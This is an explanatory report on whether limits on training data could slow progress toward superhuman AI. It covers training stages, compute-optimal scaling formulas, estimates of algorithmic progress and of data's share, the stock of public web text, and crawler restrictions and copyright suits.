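# Training Data Limits and Forecasts of Superhuman AI

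## What is training data, and how could it limit AI progress?

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, this is mostly text, including web pages, books, scientific papers and a lot of computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes, which average a little less than one English word each. The model predicts tokens, and a training algorithm measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model) to make its predictions slightly better.

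Developers have improved AI models partly by training them on more data and partly by finding or building better data. Both could get harder. The web is finite, and much of the newer, purpose-built data covers coding and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Forecasters disagree about whether data limits will delay AI that outperforms human experts.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text needs no labels, because the correct prediction is always the token that comes next in the passage, so developers could use web text with little preparation beyond filtering out junk and duplicates.

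The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but does not reliably do what a user asks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on worked examples, such as a question with a good answer or a step-by-step record of a task done well. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but a person or a stronger model has to produce each example on purpose.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs another kind of material. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes whatever scored well more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. They distinguish the environment from the task. An environment determines which actions the model can take and what effects those actions have. It might be a copy of a code repository, with the tools to edit and run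 the code. A task adds a goal, such as fixing a bug, and a grader, such as the repository's own tests, which check whether the fix works.

In RL, people supply only the task and the grader, and the model generates the text it learns from. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems led to trillions of tokens of attempts for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from earlier that year. So a small amount of human data can yield a lot of useful training data, but only if the problems are of the right difficulty. RL learns from the contrast between better and worse attempts, whereas fine-tuning can use a single good solution. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the algorithm has nothing to learn from. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.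 The stock of useful tasks therefore shrinks as models improve, in a way that a library of text does not.

The largest AI companies publish little about their data, so the clearest figures come from smaller open models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists the data used at each stage of training one such model. The training included some extra steps: a short "mid-training" run on selected text, an extension to longer documents, and preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

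| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, mathematics, code, science | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text, heavy on mathematics, code and reasoning | about 100 billion tokens |
| Long-document extension | Long documents, then a mathematics and code mix | about 214 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples | about 2.9 million examples |
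| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with instructions a program can check | 29,800 prompts |

The later stages use far fewer items, but a small amount of the right data can improve a model substantially. When Liu and colleagues trained their model on long documents, its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.1 to 62.8. Training on another 20 billion tokens, weighted toward mathematics and code and equal to less than 0.3% of the pretraining text, raised the score to 81.5 but made the model somewhat worse at handling long documents. This is one fairly small model, but larger ones show the same general trend. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025 gains have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from using more compute when the model answers.

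### Compute, algorithms and data

Analysts usually trace AI progress to compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Algorithms are the designs and training methods that turn compute into ability. Data is the hardest of the three to measure, because a token of spam counts the same as a token of a careful proof.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the training sets of language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. Its report, which Google DeepMind commissioned, treats compute as the tighter limit because existing text, images, video and audio could together support at least a few more years of growth, and because RL lets developers use compute to make data, as in the DeepSeek case. The report says data can still be the main limit for a particular application,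 especially where skills are unlikely to transfer from other areas and collecting examples takes specialist knowledge or equipment.

The inputs are also harder to separate than the list suggests. Better data lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, and the usual measurements include this gain in algorithmic progress.

### How much text more compute calls for

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model that reads less text and a smaller model that reads more. The trade-off follows from a simple approximation:

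$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is training compute, counted in single arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split, and fitted their results with this formula for the loss, the model's average prediction error:

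$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the last is the error added by training on too little text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the experiments.

The two exponents are nearly equal. If they are equal, the lowest loss for a given compute budget always comes at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, $D/N = (B/A)^{1/\alpha}$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives $\alpha$ around 0.35 and $B$ about 2.85 times $A$, which reproduces the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

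Substituting $N = D/20$ into the first formula gives $C \approx 0.3 \times D^2$, so the best number of tokens grows as the square root of compute. If compute increases 100-fold, the text and the model should each grow 10-fold. Projections by Hoffmann and colleagues show the same pattern. A model with 1 trillion parameters would need $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations and 21.2 trillion tokens, while one with 10 trillion parameters would need $1.30 \times 10^{28}$ operations, about 100 times as many, and 216 trillion tokens. That token count falls within Epoch AI's estimated range for all public human-written text.

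Text was a smaller concern under the previous rule. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a tenfold rise in compute called for only 1.8 times as much text, so a hundredfold rise called for a little over three times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had seen 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

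Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper used three methods to estimate how the best amount of training text grows with compute. The exponent came out between 0.50 and 0.54, close to a square root, so a hundredfold rise in compute would call for 10 to 12 times the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other groups have since also found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, although higher-quality data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they cautioned that extrapolating across many orders of magnitude is uncertain.

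In practice some developers use far more text than the rule recommends. The rule minimises the cost of training, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model, and a small model that has read a lot is cheaper to run. The Instella model in the table above is a good example: 7.1 trillion tokens for 16 billion parameters is about 440 tokens per parameter, where the rule would have asked for 320 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI's growth rates point the same way. The square root of a four- to fivefold rise is 2 to 2.2, and training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. (The comparison is loose, because the compute trend starts well before modern language models.)

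### Quantity, quality and coverage

The scaling rule counts tokens and treats them as interchangeable. Real shortages come in more than one kind, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers a useful division:

- **Quantity** is a shortage of more of the same. A developer has Wikipedia articles and wants further text like them.
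- **Quality** is a shortage of better material for a skill the data already teaches. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would be an example.
- **Coverage** is the absence of data for some skill or body of knowledge. A model that has read the whole web may have seen almost nothing on how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

Training data can have gaps even in fields that look well documented. Forethought gives the example that a dataset may contain many finished financial models in spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

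The formula for the loss accounts for none of this. Its $D$ is the number of tokens from a particular mixture of text, and its $L$ is the error on that same mixture. A developer can use the formula to estimate how much ten times more of the mixture would reduce the loss, but not how much worse the model performs because the mixture leaves out a skill.

People have two worries about data, which they often treat as one. The first is that data in general will run out. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that almost the entire internet has already been used for pretraining. Epoch AI thinks the largest training runs could use up public human-written text before 2030, though it expects images, video and synthetic data (data that models produce) to keep the overall supply growing. The second worry is that progress depends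 on data for a few kinds of task. "Code and math are most plentiful", one researcher told Barber and Denain about RL environments, although office work such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets was growing quickly.

Either worry could be right without the other. A company might generate unlimited mathematics problems and still have no data that could teach a model to run a production line. Making up for a general shortage of data may even worsen the second problem. Forethought judges that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more internet text, but that new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up. RL works best on tasks that are easy to grade, so developers made up for the general shortage by relying on a narrower range of data.

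How much that matters depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training. Forethought considers the transfer from RL still fairly limited, and says that if this continues, developers may have to build data for most parts of a complex job. But Epoch AI raises the possibility that the supply of general-purpose data may never become a bottleneck if synthetic data generalises well enough.

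### What the forecasts are about

The word "superhuman" means little unless it refers to specific tasks. A chess program is superhuman at chess, but most forecasters in this debate have much broader milestones in mind, and those milestones differ.

The broadest milestone is superintelligence, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also uses a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, for the full automation of coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) counts this milestone as reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

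"Automating AI research" falls between the two. It covers the whole job, including choosing which experiments to run. Forethought's version is AI-human parity, the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers, if those researchers had no AI developed after 2020. Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to follow, in which AI improves AI software in a feedback loop without needing more hardware. It expects AI to spread broadly into the rest of the economy only after that. Epoch AI declines to forecast when AI will be able to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human, because benchmarks may miss the tasks that are hardest for AI.

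As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved open problems in mathematics. They still need much more data than a person does to learn a new skill, and they are worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations.

The choice of milestone matters because some skills have much more training data than others. Coding data is abundant, but Forethought points out that there is much less data demonstrating good research taste, the judgement about which ideas deserve an experiment, and that most specialised occupations have even less. A forecaster can therefore expect the Automated Coder soon and superintelligence much later without contradiction.

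## How much of past AI progress came from better data?

Forecasts of superhuman AI usually extend two trends, growth in compute and algorithmic progress. If much of what analysts call algorithmic progress came from better training data, the second trend will last only as long as developers keep finding or making better data. Most of the evidence on how much of that progress came from better data is indirect.

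### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods and data by fixing a level of performance and asking how much less compute a newer recipe needs to reach it. If a 2020 recipe needs eight units of compute to reach some score and a 2023 recipe needs one, the gain is eightfold. The gain includes any change that reduces the compute needed, such as a better network design, a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each error) or a cleaner set of web pages.

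The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted the words of a few standard texts, mainly Wikipedia articles. They started from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for prediction error and made the value of each parameter and each token depend on the calendar year:

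$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the year a model came out, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are growth rates estimated from the results. A token in a later year counts for more than a token in an earlier one, and so does a parameter. Compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so the two growth rates add, and the doubling time for "effective compute" is

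$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

where $T_N$ and $T_D$ are the doubling times for effective parameters and effective data. The central estimate was 8.4 months. Extending that pace from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold.

Better data enters through $D_{\text{eff}}$. Suppose a team in 2022 trains on cleaner text and needs half as many tokens to predict Wikipedia equally well. The formula would count each 2022 token as two old ones, and would do the same if a better algorithm had halved the number of tokens needed. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations. When they broke down the progress between models, gains in data efficiency were much larger than gains in parameter efficiency. Between a 2012 network and OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, data efficiency accounted for 16.8% of the improvement and parameter efficiency for 2.1%. That would fit a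 large role for better data, but Anson Ho, the lead author, calls it weak evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

The 22,000 figure is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large in their data, and their 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the same period, a doubling time of 14.3 months implies a gain of roughly 350-fold, and one of 4.5 months implies a gain of more than 100 million-fold.

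### The case that it was mostly data

Ho currently guesses that, counting post-training, the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, though he thinks anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to explain because their designs are not that different. He thinks better data explains most of the gain, and credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for that view.

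Millidge, an AI researcher, made the argument in August 2025. Forecasters split progress into compute and a remainder, and then name the remainder after algorithms. He would split it into three: compute, algorithms and data. In his experience very few recent design changes had a large effect, and the main exceptions, such as RL on tasks a program can check, depended on new data anyway. His chief example is a comparison of two open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their architectures are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it close to what benchmarks test. Millidge likens this to coaching a child intensively for one exam, and expects that Llama 2 would still win at things nobody tests,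 such as recalling obscure old forum posts. (He also took the argument as a reason for somewhat longer timelines.)

Millidge based this on experience, not measurements, and the Qwen3 comparison doesn't separate data quality from quantity, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger. Spending on data provides some supporting evidence. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending reflects how much the companies think data is worth, but doesn't directly measure how much progress it caused.

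Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, gives a more concrete example. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with only about 3% of the training compute. By the usual measure, that is a more than thirtyfold gain with hardly any change in the learning algorithm. Part of the gain is an accounting effect, because analysts normally count the compute used to train the small model but not the large one. Ho also notes that some estimates try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that distillation explains it.

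In *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (Freethink, 2025), Jack Morris links each of four AI breakthroughs to a source of data that nobody had used at scale before. Image-recognition networks improved sharply in 2012 with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, made it possible to train on the text of the web. Training on human feedback used people's judgements of which answers were better, and reasoning models learned from verifiers, programs such as compilers and calculators that check an answer. Morris argues that the underlying learning methods mostly existed by the 1990s.

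Alexander Wissner-Gross made a similar argument in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), based on how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were at the time of six famous AI successes.

| Year | Success | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level speech recognition | 10 | 3 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 14 | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 17 | 0 |
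| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!* | 20 | 1 |
| 2014 | Near-human object recognition | 25 | 4 |
| 2015 | Human parity on 29 Atari games | 23 | 2 |

Wissner-Gross compared how long AI breakthroughs took to follow the algorithms and datasets they relied on. On average, they came about 18 years after the algorithms were proposed and under 3 years after the datasets became available. He concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor.

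The comparison has a weak design. Its six cases were all chosen because they succeeded and got publicity, so it misses datasets that were available for years and led to nothing. Five of the six systems used a "variant" of the old method, and a variant can be much newer than its ancestor, so the age of an algorithm depends heavily on which ancestor one picks. People also tend to build a dataset when a problem starts to look solvable, which would produce a short gap between dataset and breakthrough even if something else had been holding the field back. The obvious candidate is compute, which the comparison leaves out.

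### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the gains by rebuilding old and new methods and training them on the same web text, so none of the gains they measured could come from better data.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its effect. In a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Returning to an older optimiser required 1.67 times as much compute. Moving the normalisation step (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range) back to its old position required 87% more, and an older way of encoding word order required 44% more.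 Changing the learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

Multiplying the separate effects of four such changes predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the gain was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in the Model T. So on a small model, several years of refinements to the transformer saved about a quarter of the compute, far too little to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

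The larger gains appeared when they varied the size of the training run. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers mostly used before 2017, and fitted a power law to each:

$$L - 1.9 = A \times C^{-k}$$

$L$ is the prediction error, 1.9 is the part of the error that no model could remove, and $C$ is compute. The exponent $k$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. This difference means that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as $C^{0.39}$, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. At around $10^{15}$ operations, the LSTM needed less than 10 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same error. At around $3 \times 10^{16}$, it needed 26 times as much. An early transformer and a modern one had almost the same exponent, so later refinements did not add much to this effect.

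Gundlach and colleagues found one other large gain that depends on scale, which came from replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and text with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. They calculated that this gain reached nearly tenfold at about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. They also took from the literature a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

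The paper's first version put the gain from these changes, extrapolated to the compute of 2023, at 6,930-fold, about a third of Ho and colleagues' 22,000. A later revision lowered the figure to 3,360, about 6.5 times smaller than theirs. In both versions, most of the gain comes from the changes that depend on scale. Using the paper's original numbers, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ operations.

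If the extrapolation is even roughly right, LSTMs would have needed hundreds or thousands of times more compute than transformers to get the same results. This is a good reply to part of Morris's argument, the suggestion that without the transformer, researchers might simply have used LSTMs to learn from the web. Perhaps they would have, but the web was only usable at that scale because somebody had found an architecture that could exploit it.

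### Why the leftover is not data's share

The uncertainty in both estimates is one reason that subtracting one from the other can't show that data contributed at most three- or sixfold in a decade. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, their total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Compared with the other estimate of 22,000-fold, that leaves anywhere from a 45-fold gap to none. Ho notes that the experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ operations, and below $10^{17}$ for the LSTMs, so the estimate at the frontier is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

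Gundlach and colleagues assumed a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, which may also be too low. Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold. Using 7-fold would shrink the 6.5-fold gap to about 2-fold, and using 20-fold would remove it.

The two teams also disagree about where the gains came from. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer improved efficiency about sevenfold at frontier scale, using a model in which efficiency gains do not grow much with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of hundreds of times. The two estimates of the total gain are roughly the same, but their parts differ so much that this agreement isn't very reassuring.

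Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as only one possible explanation for the gap, alongside better tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens) and many small improvements. One co-author has since said publicly that the paper should not be read as evidence that better data made all the difference. He thinks many specific innovations led to many specific differences in capability, which are hard to add up in one unit.

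The bigger problem is that both papers measure prediction error on ordinary text, while people mostly care whether a model can fix a bug or solve an equation. A million worked solutions to mathematics problems could make a model much better at mathematics but barely change how well it predicts Wikipedia. Better data could therefore have greatly improved useful skills while accounting for little of the 22,000-fold gain.

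### Changing the data and the model separately

A more direct test is to train old and new model recipes on old and new data, with the same compute, and compare their scores on tasks. Millidge had proposed roughly this experiment and predicted that data would matter more than recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models from scratch on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations.

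| What changed | 2019 version | 2025 version | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo 2 | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Training text | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Both together | GPT-2 on OpenWebText | OLMo 2 on UltraFineWeb | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on crawls of the whole web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

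Data produced a much larger gain than the model recipe, but the last row shows that the two gains are not independent in compute terms. If they were, they would multiply to about 44-fold, and the measured joint gain was only about 15-fold. The share credited to data therefore depends on the order of counting. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about nine-tenths of the joint gain if it improves first, but only about half if the model recipe improves first. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that result doesn't carry over to compute savings. Even half would be a big share for something people usually don't mention when they talk about algorithms.

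Their results may not apply to the largest models. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022 to test their scaling rule, used about 60,000 times as much compute as the biggest run in this experiment. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on junk. A large model can absorb more mediocre text, and hard filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to show the model the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper that found data filtering helps less as compute grows. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of web datasets at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations, with a claimed tenfold efficiency gain for the best dataset, although most common datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

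Small runs also understate the contribution of model recipes. Much of the work on architecture made huge training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, and small experiments don't measure that benefit. The choice of benchmark matters too. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because the tests favor ordinary English prose.

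Patel and Han's biggest omission is synthetic data, expert-written examples and RL tasks, the kinds of data Millidge had most in mind. They mostly compared different selections from the same web crawl, so their 12-fold gain covers only better filtering and broader scraping.

### Gains after pretraining

Those newer kinds of data probably matter more at the frontier. In 2026 OpenAI published the prediction error of its base models, which barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models became much more useful over that time, so Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The figures may not be fully comparable, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer along the way and had only a small set of held-out text.

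Prediction error still matters. It has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once their prediction error fell to a certain level.

Progress in post-training is also hard to attribute to either data or algorithms. RL is an algorithm, but it needs tasks and graders that people build, and the attempts the model learns from are new data. In the year before Ho wrote, capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a more natural explanation for this than scale. He adds that companies publish too little about post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

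Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, argues indirectly for the importance of data. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can copy data by querying a public model and training on its answers, but it cannot copy training tricks that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if tricks were driving most of the progress. But rivals can learn many tricks from published research, including DeepSeek's detailed accounts of its own. Fast progress of any kind also makes catching up easier, because the compute needed to match last year's best model keeps falling.

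## Is human-written text for training running out?

In *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are usable for training, and projected that the largest training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. The estimated supply is about nine times larger, and how long that gap lasts depends mostly on how fast training sets grow.

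### How much text there is

Nobody can count the web's pages directly, so Villalobos and colleagues started by estimating the size of Google's search index. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each appears in a large sample of clean web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also 250 billion, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

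An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

$$\frac{250 \text{ billion pages} \times 7{,}000 \text{ bytes}}{4 \text{ bytes per token}} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

Villalobos and colleagues report 510 trillion tokens. This differs from the product of the central values because they simulated the full range of each input, and those ranges are skewed.

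Much of this text is low quality. Based on other teams' filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers can train on 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. That leaves roughly 100 trillion tokens. They then multiplied this by three to five, because a model also learns from training on the same text again. The midpoints of both ranges give about 400 trillion tokens. Their headline estimate is a rounder 300 trillion, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

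The 300 trillion tokens include repeated use of the same text. Without repeats, there are only 60 to 100 trillion tokens of good text.

Applied to past years, the method shows almost no growth in Google's index over a decade, although people keep adding pages. Google may drop weak pages as it finds better ones, and between 2% and 16% of links go dead each year. Villalobos and colleagues settled on growth of 0% to 10% a year. As a cross-check, they estimated that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024 and about 3,100 trillion over the internet's history. That total includes private posts, so it is an upper bound.

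### Why other estimates are so much lower

Epoch AI's first version of the paper, from 2022, estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. It assumed that good training data was about half filtered web pages and half curated text, such as books and scientific papers, and curated text is scarce. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Counting repeated training on the same text raised it another two- to fivefold. Together these changes raise the estimate to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens, in the lower part of the new range.

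The old prediction came true in a narrow sense, because Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the supposed total supply.

In a technical supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues still put the stock of high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and add that training sets are approaching this limit. They cite Epoch AI's 2024 paper but do not derive the figure, which matches the 2022 estimate. They probably kept the older number, which uses a narrower definition of quality and doesn't allow for training on the same text more than once. The figure can't be a ceiling on what developers train on, because several models have been trained on more. The report's main forecast doesn't treat it as a ceiling either, since it projects that compute for the largest training runs will grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits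 in energy, chips or data. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also judged that there was probably enough pretraining data until 2030.

### When training sets would reach the limit

Villalobos and colleagues projected the growth of training sets in two ways. They fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, a period when training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year. They also projected the growth of compute and converted it into tokens, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The two projections agree until about 2030, when the one based on compute starts to slow. With the two weighted equally, the combined projection reaches the stock of human-written text in 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032.

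These dates assume that developers follow the 20-token rule, but many use more text. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the projected date moves up to 2027, and with 100 times as many, to 2025.

A much simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Start with Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and apply the 2.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reported in 2025. The largest training set would hold about 41 trillion tokens in 2025, 109 trillion in 2026 and 295 trillion in 2027. In general, the number of years until training sets reach the stock is

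$$t = \frac{\ln(S / D_0)}{\ln g}$$

where $S$ is the stock, $D_0$ is the size of the training set at the start and $g$ is the growth factor per year. Here that is $\ln 20 / \ln 2.7$, or three years. The table shows the year in which training sets would reach the stock under other assumptions, always starting from 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

| Usable stock | 1.5-fold growth a year | 2-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
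|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2029 | 2027 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2031 | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 2034 | 2030 | 2029 | 2028 |

If training datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, even a tenfold error in the size of the stock moves the projected date of running out by only 2.3 years. Pablo Villalobos likewise told Nature in December 2024 that ten times more data would allow about three years of scaling. The growth rate matters more. If it fell from 2.7-fold to 1.5-fold, the central estimate would move from 2027 to 2031.

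### How large training sets are now

Growth has probably slowed. If the 2.7-fold trend continued, the largest training sets would contain about 110 trillion tokens in 2026, but the figures developers have published are far lower. DeepSeek trained the smaller V4 model on 32 trillion tokens and the larger one on 33 trillion. The model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) was trained on about 19.7 trillion, and the one in *Motif 3* (2026) on about 12.5 trillion. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how a newly formed team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion.

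Training sets grew from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to DeepSeek's 33 trillion in two years, or about 1.5-fold a year, the slowest rate in the table. Epoch AI had expected some slowdown as developers shifted compute to reinforcement learning.

(The counts are only roughly comparable. Motif's tokenizer packs more text into each token, so its 12.5 trillion would be more than 15 trillion with other common tokenizers. Solar Open's total includes 4.5 trillion tokens that models wrote.)

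This comparison leaves out the companies that probably have the largest training sets, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish theirs. Compute gives a rough idea of how large such sets might be. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If all of that had gone into pretraining, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies a training set of about 41 trillion tokens, and 100 tokens per parameter implies about 91 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues used the same method to estimate 13 trillion for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

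A training set of 40 to 90 trillion tokens would be well short of 300 trillion but close to the 60 to 100 trillion tokens of good text available without repetition. The biggest developers may therefore already depend on repeated text and on text written by models.

### Websites and publishers that block AI companies

The estimates above treat everything in Google's index as available, but website owners increasingly restrict its use. They can add instructions that tell crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to stay away, or ban AI training in their terms of use. Shayne Longpre of the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, and colleagues tracked these restrictions in the best and most heavily used sources in three popular web datasets. Nature reported that site owners had restricted less than 3% of the tokens in these sources in 2023 and between 20%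 and 33% in 2024.

By the formula above, losing a third of the whole stock would bring the date forward by only about five months at 2.7-fold annual growth, or a year at 1.5-fold. This understates the damage because the restricted pages are among the most useful, but it may also overstate it because the instructions only stop crawlers that obey them.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital filed a similar suit in April 2024. The AI companies argue that a model may learn from public text as a person does, which would make the copying fair use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so the settlement was for the pirated downloads. If other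 courts decide that training requires payment, text will cost more. Longpre expects academics to suffer most, because they can't afford the deals that large companies can.

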